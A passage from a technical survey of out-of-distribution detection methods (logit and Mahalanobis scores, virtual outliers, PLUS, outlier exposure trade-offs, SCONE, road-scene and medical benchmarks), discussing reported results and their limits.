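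The opposite error occurs on the "striped" images in Textures, where all the logit-based scores tested performed about as well as random guessing. A ResNet-50 gave many of these images high confidence and placed them far from the boundaries between classes. ImageNet-1K includes zebras and tigers, so stripes may count as evidence for a known class. OpenOOD counts Textures as far-OOD, so this failure suggests that how hard an input is to detect depends on which of its properties the classifier uses, as well as on its overall similarity to the ID data.

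Combining the two families of scores does not reliably help. Li and colleagues added a standardised Mahalanobis score to a standardised softmax score. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Averaging over several networks

Another proposal is to look at how much several plausible networks disagree. Given the training data, one can assign a probability to each setting of the weights $\theta$ and average the predictions. Writing $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, the uncertainty then splits into two parts:

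$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which is high for the desk. The second term is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks disagree. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, each is confident but their average is 0.5, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

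Li and colleagues object that disagreement disappears as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. They showed this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a range of plausible last layers on fixed ResNet-18 features. As the training set grew, the last layers became more alike, and OOD detection worsened towards the level of a single network.

The experiment does not settle the question for whole networks. A linear layer on fixed features has few ways to fit a large training set, but two deep networks can agree on every cat and dog and still disagree on every airplane. Such disagreement could persist however much ID data the networks are trained on. To detect OOD inputs, it would also have to be greater on unknown inputs than on ambiguous known ones, and the training data cannot guarantee that.

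### Adding an "unseen" class

Li and colleagues consider adding a class for everything unknown the most natural fix, because the classifier then directly predicts whether an input is unknown. They tested this with a ResNet-18 whose ID classes were keyboards and porcupines. The extra class contained pictures of cups and skyscrapers, and the test inputs came from the rest of CIFAR-100.

The extra class detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, one of the training outliers. It missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines, an in-distribution (ID) class, than to outliers such as cups or skyscrapers. To quantify this, Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to measure the similarity between class names. Detection worked when a test class was close to the training outliers and failed when it was closer to the ID classes.

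The cups and skyscrapers determine the outlier density $q$ in the ratio $p/q$. A hamster lies where both $p$ and $q$ are close to zero, so the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates. The test is unusually hard because it uses only two outlier classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved as they increased the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30, so a broader extra class would probably cover more of CIFAR-100. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it would happen with a large, varied outlier collection.

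### Better density models can be worse detectors

VOS and NPOS both begin by estimating where the ID features lie, and NPOS aims to do this more accurately. A more accurate density estimate does not guarantee a better detector, as the one-dimensional density example showed, and Li and colleagues found cases where it gives a worse one.

One experiment fitted a Gaussian to each class's ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, as in the Mahalanobis score. It then blended $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. More blending made the Gaussians fit held-out in-distribution data worse but steadily raised the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD.

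The Mahalanobis score may miss near inputs because it gives too much weight to directions in which the features vary little. For example, if the features have a variance of 0.01 in one direction and 1 in another, the score weights squared deviations by 100 and 1. If OOD inputs deviate mainly in the second direction, small fluctuations in the first can obscure the difference. Averaging the covariance matrix equally with the identity matrix reduces this effect, because the variances become 0.505 and 1, and the weights about 2 and 1.

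Models of whole images did no better. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP networks, a type of normalizing flow, on pictures of celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The worst density models were poor detectors, but beyond some point AUROC fell as the density model improved. They also used the denoising error of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K as a score, which failed badly on Textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist. The model could often denoise pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. Such models seem to learn local patterns that many kinds of image share.

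Even a perfect density can be a poor OOD score. Suppose half of the ID pictures show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over 10. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A model that captures these frequencies will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which doesn't help detect pictures of other animals. Li and colleagues conclude that the density should be over a coarser description of the image, but which details to ignore depends on what the user wants to count as OOD.

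Some researchers replace density with typicality, checking whether an input has the properties that nearly all ID data share. This also requires choosing which properties to check. A vector of 512 standard normal features has a length close to 22.6, as in the discussion of VOS, and the average of its entries is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.044. A vector of 512 ones has a typical length, but its average is 1, more than 22 standard deviations from zero. The reverse holds for the vector of zeros, whose average is typical but whose length is 0.

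### Which weights the virtual outliers train

These results show a limit on what a sampler in feature space can achieve. If a near-OOD class has the same distribution of features as an ID class, every score computed from those features has an AUROC of 50% between the two. Virtual outliers can help here only if training also changes the feature extractor, the part of the network that computes the features.

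Du and colleagues feed their virtual outliers into the last layer only. The implementation in the open-source library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*), partly taken from the VOS training script, also treats the stored features used to generate them as constants. The outlier part of the loss therefore updates the last layer, the class weights in the energy and the small network $\phi$, but not the feature extractor.

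The ID half of the loss does reach the extractor, because the energies of real images depend on all the layers. With $W_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$, it moves the features of an ID image in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{unc}}}{\partial h(x)}=\frac{\phi'(E(x))}{1+e^{-\phi(E(x))}}\sum_k\pi_k W_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of class $k$, adjusted by VOS's class weights. The sum points towards the weights of the predicted class. The fraction is largest for ID images that the detector mistakes for outliers, as long as $\phi$ is roughly linear. Virtual outliers thus influence which ID images move most, and through the last layer also the direction. But every such update makes known images look more like members of their class, and none of them directly rewards the network for noticing how a fox differs from a dog.

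NPOS has a similar structure. Tao and colleagues feed the outliers only into $\phi$, while the ID images also pass through the extractor. They do not specify whether the outliers pass gradients back to the features used to make them. Those features come from a queue that includes earlier iterations, so the outlier half of the loss presumably trains only $\phi$, which NPOS discards before testing. In the main experiments, training also updates only the last two blocks of CLIP's image encoder, so it cannot recover information that the earlier blocks have lost.

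A toy model shows why ID images alone are not enough. Describe each image by two numbers, $u$, which varies among the dogs, and $s$, which is 0 for every dog and 1 for every fox. Let the network compute the features

$$h=(u,\;\theta s),\qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}=(0,\;s)$$

On dogs, $s=0$ and the derivative is zero, so no loss computed from dog images can change $\theta$. Virtual outliers can't change it either, because they are fixed vectors that don't depend on $\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at zero, foxes keep the same features as dogs. If it starts at another value, weight decay gradually erases the difference by shrinking all weights. An outlier image with $s=1$ gives a non-zero derivative, so training on it can train the network to preserve the difference.

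Real networks are less clear-cut, since each weight affects many features and changes learned from dogs can carry over to foxes. NPOS's outliers greatly improved far-OOD detection on ImageNet-100, so this indirect route has some effect. But chance largely determines whether it restores a distinction that near-OOD detection needs.

Outlier exposure and the methods that generate images for training avoid this restriction when they update the whole network. SynOOD does not, because it keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed. Even when training updates every layer, the network may learn the wrong difference between in-distribution images and outliers. Doorenbos and colleagues traced much of the benefit of generated outliers to low-level image statistics, which can separate a generated fox from a photographed dog without any information about foxes.

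### Spurious correlation

The classifier misses the dog that resembles a cat because of something it did not learn. Spurious correlations cause other misses, because the classifier has picked up irrelevant cues. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* credits Ming, Yin and Li (2022), among others, with exploring how these correlations harm OOD detection.

Waterbirds provides a convenient illustration. Suppose water birds and land birds are equally common, and 95% of water birds but only 5% of land birds appear on water. A picture of empty water gives no evidence about the shape of a bird, so a classifier that makes the best use of both cues assigns it to the water birds with a probability of

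$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.05}=0.95$$

Its confidence on this OOD image equals the strength of the correlation. If the correlation were 70%, confidence would be 70%.

Now suppose the bird's shape also favours the correct class by 19 to 1. A water bird on water gets odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7%. A water bird on land gets odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, because the two cues cancel. The empty water therefore gets a higher softmax probability than a water bird on land. This ranking is consistent with the training data, in which the background did predict the label.

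Adding more virtual outliers around the features might not help, because the features of empty water may lie well inside the water-bird class. ASCOOD addresses this case by creating outliers that keep the background but destroy the bird. Other methods, such as BackMix, use in-painting to obtain background images for training.

### Measuring deviation within the predicted class

At least on ResNets, part of the ordinary Mahalanobis score's error can be corrected using only ID data, although Li and colleagues describe detection with classifiers trained only on such data as flawed, "with no easy fix". *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that Müller and Hein's scaling of the feature vectors raises the score's AUROC in the near-OOD tests for ImageNet-1K from 55.4% to 74.7% on a ResNet-50, but only from 79.0% to 79.9% on a ViT-B/16.

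Shin and Kim argue that far-OOD inputs mostly fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class, whereas near-OOD inputs activate these features about as much as ID inputs do. Scores that measure how unusual an input is overall therefore miss near-OOD inputs. Their method, PLUS, instead measures whether the input has an unusual combination of values in the directions that matter for its predicted class.

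Shin and Kim find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each feature vector as a combination of a few learned directions. Theirs has 6,144 directions and uses at most 32 for any image. For each class $c$, PLUS takes the 16 directions that are most active on average and turns them into perpendicular axes, which form the columns of a matrix $Q_c$. PLUS has to fix the 16 directions for each class because two images of the same class typically share only a small fraction of their active directions.

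With $\bar h(x)$ for the features scaled to length one and $m_c$ for their mean in the predicted class, PLUS computes

$$u=Q_c^{\top}\big(\bar h(x)-m_c\big),\qquad z_{\text{PLUS}}(x)=u^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}u$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of that class alone within its 16 dimensions. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 along the first and 25 along the second. PLUS then standardises $z_{\text{PLUS}}$ on ID validation images and adds half of it to the standardised score of an existing detector. It does not change the classifier.

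Shin and Kim tested 18 detectors on seven networks with OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K data. Near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The table shows AUROC before and after adding PLUS:

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 76.0% → 79.3% | 85.2% → 89.6% | 73.5% → 78.1% | 86.0% → 88.4% |
| Energy | 75.9% → 80.7% | 89.5% → 93.0% | 62.4% → 73.3% | 79.0% → 85.9% |
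| Nearest neighbour | 68.6% → 75.3% | 90.3% → 94.1% | 73.9% → 78.6% | 90.7% → 91.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% → 81.3% | 95.7% → 95.6% | 53.2% → 70.5% | 51.6% → 72.2% |

Detectors that had been doing badly, such as ASH on the transformer, gained the most. Combining any two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim also tried adding an established detector instead of PLUS. On ResNet-50 this raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.9 points on average, compared with 4.8 for PLUS. Adding PLUS also improved all 714 pairs of detectors they tried, so it contributes information that the other scores lack.

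Their ablation separates the choice of directions from the choice of covariance. It starts from the Mahalanobis score on scaled features and adds different signals:

| Added signal | ViT-B/16, near | ResNet-50, near | Swin-T, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87% | 74.71% | 78.92% |
| PLUS | 81.23% | 78.22% | 80.90% |
| PLUS's directions, one covariance for all classes | 80.61% | 74.79% | 80.35% |
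| Random directions, separate covariances | 79.57% | 74.47% | 78.49% |
| Principal components of each class, separate covariances | 81.64% | 76.69% | 81.42% |

Random directions gave no benefit. A shared covariance kept part of the gain on the two transformers, one of which is Swin-T, but almost none on ResNet-50. Ordinary principal components did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder on both transformers, so the autoencoder matters less than the method's description suggests.

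PLUS works on fixed features and learns only from ID data, so its gains show that some near-OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in ways that the features retain but standard scores do not capture. Li and colleagues' claim that irrelevant features "cannot be fully identified" without OOD data still stands, because the gains are modest. On Shin and Kim's three main networks, the best near-OOD AUROC with PLUS was 81.6%, below the 82.2% that ASH reached in 2023 on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. PLUS also improves far-OOD detection in most cases, so the gap between far-OOD and near-OOD performance does not always shrink. For softmax probability on ResNet-50, it grew from 9.2 to 10.3 points.

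The results on Textures again show that the useful directions depend on the OOD data. On ViT-B/16 and on Swin-T, PLUS improved nine detectors on Textures and made the other nine worse. According to Shin and Kim, pictures of pure texture, which contain no object, deviate little within the subspace of the predicted class.

The ablation suggests that the shape of each class matters more for outlier synthesis than the two main samplers, VOS and NPOS, allow for. VOS uses one covariance for all classes, and NPOS adds noise of equal size in every direction. GCOS follows the shape of each class but places its outliers along the directions that vary least, whereas the PLUS results suggest placing them along the directions in which a class is most active. Even outliers placed there could only train the last layers to use differences that the features already contain.

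## Tests closer to deployment: shifted images, road scenes, medicine and text

In most of the tests so far, inputs from known classes closely resemble the training data. After deployment, lenses get dirty, the weather changes and hospitals replace their scanners, so a detector also receives inputs from known classes that look different from the training examples. Researchers imitate these conditions with public datasets, and none of the experiments below ran on a deployed system.

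### Full-spectrum detection

A full-spectrum test adds covariate-shifted pictures of the known classes to the ID test data. The detector should accept a blurred dog or a drawing of a dog and still flag a fox. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues take the shifted pictures from three sources:

- ImageNet-C distorts ordinary ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.
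- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings.
- ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

The OOD images are the same as in the standard test, so any drop in AUROC comes from the shifted images. The results are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. GradNorm scores an input by the size of a gradient, and SHE compares an input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

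| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD data. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It did worse than softmax probability in the standard test but better in the full-spectrum one. Training with AugMix raised SHE's near-OOD result from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best in the comparison, but left its far-OOD result unchanged. In more recent full-spectrum tests, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that ASH did best among detectors that modify the network's activations.

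The averages hide how badly detectors handle the shifted pictures themselves. If these make up a fraction $w$ of the ID test data, then

$$A_{\text{full}}=(1-w)\,A_{\text{clean}}+w\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

OpenOOD uses 45,000 clean pictures and about 50,000 shifted ones, so $w$ is about 0.53. For softmax probability on near-OOD data, $A_{\text{shifted}}$ is about 47%, so the detector ranks a shifted picture of a known class below a picture of an unknown class slightly more than half the time. For MOS, $A_{\text{shifted}}$ is about 60%.

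Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept shifted images, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and because flagging it discards an answer that the classifier might have got right. *ClusterMine* (2025) makes a similar case.

But the classifier often gets these pictures wrong. Its accuracy falls from 76.2% on clean pictures to 54.4% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the shifted ones. Someone who relies on the classifier may want a warning about the other 65%, yet a full-spectrum test counts each such warning as an error. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* apparently gives detectors credit for flagging covariate shift, including images altered to mislead the classifier. The same detector could therefore rank high under one convention and low under the other.

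### What outlier exposure costs

Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on shifted images. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using OpenOOD's TIN-597 as the outliers. They tested both on images of the same classes from the STL-10 and CINIC-10 datasets, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these shifted images by over 10%. The researchers attribute this drop to the training objective, which rewards uncertainty on a large and varied set of images.

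Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured the same effect for several methods by adding Gaussian noise to the ID test images. For CIFAR-10, the outliers in the table are shrunken ImageNet images, and all the OOD tests are far-OOD. For ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the OOD tests include SSB-hard and NINCO. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID, and DUL is the paper's own method.

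| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy with noise | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | ImageNet-200, accuracy with noise | ImageNet-200, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 87.35% | 41.96% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% | 74.75% | 53.62% |
| Energy, trained with outliers | 79.03% | 3.61% | 73.31% | 59.73% |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% | 75.59% | 49.14% |

Outlier exposure lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on noisy pictures by almost 15 points. Its accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96%, so testing on those alone would have missed the drop. With TIN-597 as the outliers, the drop was about 7 points.

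On ImageNet-200 there was hardly any loss, but also little gain in detection. The source of the outliers may explain part of this difference. Shrunken ImageNet pictures differ from CIFAR-10 in image quality as well as content, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can learn to treat unusual image quality as a sign of an outlier. It would then treat noisy images as outliers too. That cue is missing when the ID data and outliers both come from ImageNet.

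The loss of accuracy on noisy pictures also depends on the weight given to the penalty in training. In separate runs on CIFAR-10, a very small weight on the energy penalty lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7%, while the error on noisy pictures stayed at about 9.5%. A weight a thousand times larger lowered FPR95 to 6.1% but raised the error to 24.4%. For outlier exposure, even the smallest weight tested lowered FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% but raised the error from 9.6% to 13.6%.

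Virtual outliers may do less harm of this kind, since NPOS hardly changed accuracy on corrupted CIFAR pictures.

### Why detection and robustness conflict

Zhang, Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the classification loss for shifted images. In a simplified version of their argument, a network with $K$ classes assigns probability $p_y$ to a shifted image's true class. The loss $-\log p_y$ is at least $1-p_y$, which is $1-1/K$ for a uniform prediction. A low loss on shifted images therefore requires predictions far from uniform, whereas outlier exposure rewards uniform predictions on new classes.

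Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the outlier exposure penalty on images of new classes, whose minimum is $\log K$. Let $d$ limit how differently the network can behave on the two kinds of image. More exactly, it is the largest amount by which two classifiers in the family can disagree more on shifted images than on images of new classes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}[-\log p_y]\;\ge\;1-\frac1K-d-\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(L_{\text{new}}-\log K)}$$

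As training lowers the penalty, the last term shrinks and the bound rises. With ten classes, the penalty at its minimum and $d=0.2$, the loss on shifted images is at least 0.7.

The bound only matters if $d$ is small. If a network can tell a noisy dog from a fox, it can be confident about the dog and uncertain about the fox, so $d$ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice because new classes are so varied that some will resemble shifted pictures of known ones. This argument is plausible for near-OOD data but harder to defend for the house numbers and textures in their CIFAR tests.

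The theorem also concerns the loss, not accuracy. If the true class gets a probability of 0.11 and nine others get about 0.099 each, the loss is 2.2 but the answer is still correct. The theorem therefore makes the measured drop in accuracy plausible but does not imply it.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

DUL avoids the conflict by using different quantities for detection and classification. Its network outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The prediction is the mean of this distribution:

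$$p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_K}$$

The values (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give predicted probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, but the second distribution is much wider. DUL uses this width to detect OOD inputs, much as the energy score uses the overall level of the logits.

DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on auxiliary outliers. The loss rewards a wider distribution on each outlier and penalises any change in the prediction. The network can therefore mark an image as unfamiliar without becoming less certain about its class.

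Adding the second term to energy training with outliers raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures from 79.0% to 87.5%, but also raised FPR95 from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure restored accuracy to 87.4% but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, because outlier exposure trains the model to make uniform predictions on outliers, while the second term trains it to keep those predictions unchanged.

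DUL is the only method in the paper that combines strong detection with no loss of accuracy on noisy pictures. It still needs auxiliary outliers, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is less firm on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy on noisy pictures had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. On ImageNet-200 its AUROC was 89.3%, compared with 88.3% for the largest logit of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

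### Learning from unlabelled data in use

A system in use collects inputs all the time, although nobody has labelled them. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe such "wild" data as a mixture of ordinary ID inputs, shifted inputs from known classes and inputs from new classes:

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)P_{\text{in}}+\pi_c P_{\text{shifted}}+\pi_s P_{\text{new}}$$

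SCONE builds on an earlier method, WOODS, which accepts an input if its energy is below zero. WOODS trains the network to flag as many wild inputs as possible while accepting about 95% of the labelled ID data and classifying them well. This works if the wild data contain only ID inputs and inputs from new classes. If they also contain shifted images, the network learns to flag those too, and its predictions for them become less certain.

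SCONE requires the energy of ID inputs to be below a negative margin $\eta$ instead of just below zero. Shifted pictures usually have features close to those of clean ones, so lowering the energy of clean pictures lowers theirs as well. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with wild data that were 50% noisy pictures and 10% house numbers:

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy on noisy pictures | FPR95 against house numbers |
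|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

An ordinary classifier had 75.1% accuracy on the noisy pictures and an FPR95 of 35.6% with the energy score, and SCONE with a margin of −10 improved on both. Outlier exposure that treated the wild data as outliers reached an FPR95 of 0.8%, but its accuracy on noisy pictures was only 37.6%. On ImageNet-100, SCONE had higher accuracy on noisy pictures than WOODS (65.3% compared with 44.5%) but a worse FPR95 against plants (27.1% compared with 10.5%). SCONE therefore improves the trade-off between accuracy on noisy pictures and outlier detection but does not remove it.

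Bai and colleagues also prove that a large enough margin guarantees correct answers on shifted inputs, for two classes with logits $g/2$ and $-g/2$. Suppose each shifted input lies within a distance $\delta$ of an ID input of the same class, and $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The condition is

$$\eta<-\log2-\tfrac12L\delta$$

When the energy is this low, $|g|$ must exceed $L\delta$, so moving a distance $\delta$ cannot change the sign of $g$. With $L=2$ and $\delta=3$, the margin has to be below −3.69. In this two-class model the energy is $-\log(e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2})$, which never exceeds −0.69. A detector with its threshold at zero would therefore accept every input, so the proof is informative about classification but not detection.

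The wild data in these experiments contain the same kind of noise and the same OOD collection as the test. In terms of the ratio $p/q$, the training outliers have the density of the OOD inputs met in use, which researchers have to guess when they use other methods. This is realistic for a system that receives the same sort of unknown input every week, but not for one that encounters an object for the first time. SCONE also lost its advantage when Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained it with ImageNet pictures as the outliers. Its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures was 78.8%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to wild data that change over time.

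### Road scenes

For a self-driving car, missing an object may be worse than mislabelling it. Object detectors learn to treat everything outside their classes as background, so they may draw no box around a sheep on the road. VOS and similar methods score only the boxes the detector has drawn, so they cannot flag an object it missed.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, therefore train the detector to find unknown objects as well as to recognise them as unknown. Their method, SynOE-OD, has four steps:

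1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, which gives 90 categories, such as penguins, sofas and sheets of styrofoam.
2. Stable Diffusion paints these objects into real street scenes, either on free stretches of road or in place of a known object.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for objects named in text, checks each result and draws a tight box around the new object.
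4. An ordinary detector trains on the edited scenes with one extra class for everything unknown.

The third step matters because the generator's output often doesn't match the prompt. For example, 1,307 of the 9,952 cars it was supposed to replace came out as cars again. The researchers restored those to the original picture and discarded the boxes of edits that contained no recognisable object. The main training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 synthetic ones.

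The main measure is average precision (AP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. It averages over ten requirements for how closely a box must match the true one, from 50% to 95% overlap. The tests come from OoDIS, a benchmark of real street scenes with unusual objects:

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with a set of text prompts | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
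| SynOE-OD, ResNet-50 detector | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
| SynOE-OD, larger Swin-L detector | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

The results are best on RoadObstacle, where isolated objects lie on the road ahead, much as in the edited training scenes. RoadAnomaly's web pictures include flocks of sheep, while the training scenes contain at most three outliers each. AP on RoadAnomaly was only 3% to 7% for small objects, but over 60% for large ones.

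Ilyas and colleagues also retrained VOS on the unedited versions of the same street scenes. The next table shows how many unknown objects each method found, followed by its false alarms. The ordinary detector has no class for unknown objects, so every box it drew counts as an attempt to find one. LostAndFound is another dataset, which shows small obstacles on roads.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD, ResNet-50 |
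|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

VOS found 3% of the obstacles on RoadObstacle, because its virtual outliers do not train the detector to draw new boxes. SynOE-OD found 85%, but half of its alarms were false. It missed 43% and 35% of the objects on the other two collections, where between two-thirds and three-quarters of its alarms were false. With a stricter confidence threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more objects.

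The comparison with VOS reflects more than where each method places its outliers. SynOE-OD also draws on what Stable Diffusion and Grounding DINO learned from other images, and its detectors had trained on large collections of everyday objects before seeing any street scenes. The ResNet-50 detector, for example, had trained on COCO, which includes sheep and dogs. But pretraining alone is not enough. Without outliers, the same detector reached an AP of only 12.0% on RoadObstacle and 2.4% on RoadAnomaly.

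Twenty of ChatGPT's 90 categories also occur in the test sets. Removing them lowered AP by at most 1.5 points for the ResNet-50 detector. For Grounding DINO, it lowered AP on LostAndFound from 29.2% to 25.6%, but removing 20 other categories that do not occur in the test sets lowered it to 25.1%. The detector therefore seems to benefit more from the variety of categories than from their overlap with the test sets.

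Accurate boxes made a much larger difference. Using the original boxes instead of the corrected ones reduced AP on RoadObstacle from 46.9% to 1.3%. Leaving 2,741 synthetic objects in the scenes unlabelled reduced AP on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 20.0%, because each one trained the detector to ignore unknown objects. The number of edited images mattered less, since a quarter of them gave most of the improvement.

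The extra class lowered average AP on known objects from 40.8% to 38.8%. AP fell by 1.2 points for cars, but by 3.5 for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, because bicycles and trailers are rare and the generator had painted over many of their examples. Longer training improves detection of known objects but worsens detection of unknown ones. Between the first and fourth pass over the data, AP on known objects rose from about 34% to 41%, while AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings on three of the test collections, so their results may somewhat overstate performance.

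These experiments are good evidence that a detector trained on painted outliers can detect real obstacles in recorded images. They score each image separately, so they do not establish whether a moving car would detect an obstacle in time to stop.

### Medicine

Medical images are some of the clearest examples of near-OOD data, because an X-ray of a new disease may differ only in small details from an X-ray of a familiar one. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, imagine a hospital that diagnoses X-rays automatically and, every weekend, checks that week's images for new diseases. Like SCONE, the detector can learn from unlabelled images that may include the new class.

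A method called ERD makes several copies of the trained classifier. For each copy, it picks a different class, gives that label to every unlabelled image, and fine-tunes the copy on these images together with the correctly labelled training data. If the false label is "pneumonia", the copy soon learns to give it to images of a new disease, because no correct label contradicts it. For healthy lungs, the training data contain many similar images labelled "healthy", so the copy takes longer to learn the false label, and ERD stops training before it does. The copies then mostly agree on known conditions and disagree on new ones, and their average disagreement is the detection score.

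Țifrea and colleagues tested ERD on medical images with unseen diseases as the near-OOD data and report that it clearly outperformed earlier methods that use unlabelled data. They also split the classes of standard image datasets in half, using one half as ID data and treating the other as new. On CIFAR-100, ERD had an AUROC of 81%, compared with 78% for an ordinary ensemble and 74% for outlier exposure. At the threshold where ERD detected 95% of the new-class images, it also flagged 59% of the ID images.

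If a hospital's detector performed like that and 10 of 1,000 X-rays showed a new disease, doctors would review about 584 ordinary X-rays to find nine or ten new cases. The unlabelled data in the main experiments were also half OOD, a far higher share than a hospital would normally see, although Țifrea and colleagues report that the method still works with considerably fewer OOD examples.

Karzanov and Detyniecki used retinal images to test synthesised outliers on unfamiliar diseases. GCOS did better than VOS, but the detector still scored an image of an unfamiliar disease as more typical than an ordinary image in almost a quarter of comparisons.

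A change of scanner is a different problem from a new disease. The detector should accept images from the new scanner if the classifier still works on them, but flagging them is useful if it doesn't, even though the diseases are familiar. Tests on medical images therefore need to measure the classifier's accuracy on shifted images as well as the detector's AUROC. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides open benchmarks for detectors on medical images, which should make comparisons easier to repeat.

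### Text

Li and colleagues also tested detectors on BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD data were SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

Four scores based on the logits, including softmax probability and energy, had an FPR95 of 95.0% to 95.7% on SNLI. A random score would accept 95% of OOD inputs, so these scores did no better than chance. Detection was also poor on QNLI, where the paper's main text gives an FPR95 above 92% but its table lists values from 82.6% to 88.4%.

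The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in the source of its sentences, so it is a covariate shift. Under OpenOOD's convention, a detector should accept SNLI's sentence pairs as long as BART still labels them correctly. QNLI is closer to a new task, because its label depends on whether a sentence answers a question.

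A test of semantic shift in text needs new topics or labels in otherwise similar writing. Balachandran's test on newsgroup posts comes closer to this. The network's features preserved much of the difference between posts about Mac hardware and posts on the known topics, but the detection scores did not reflect it.
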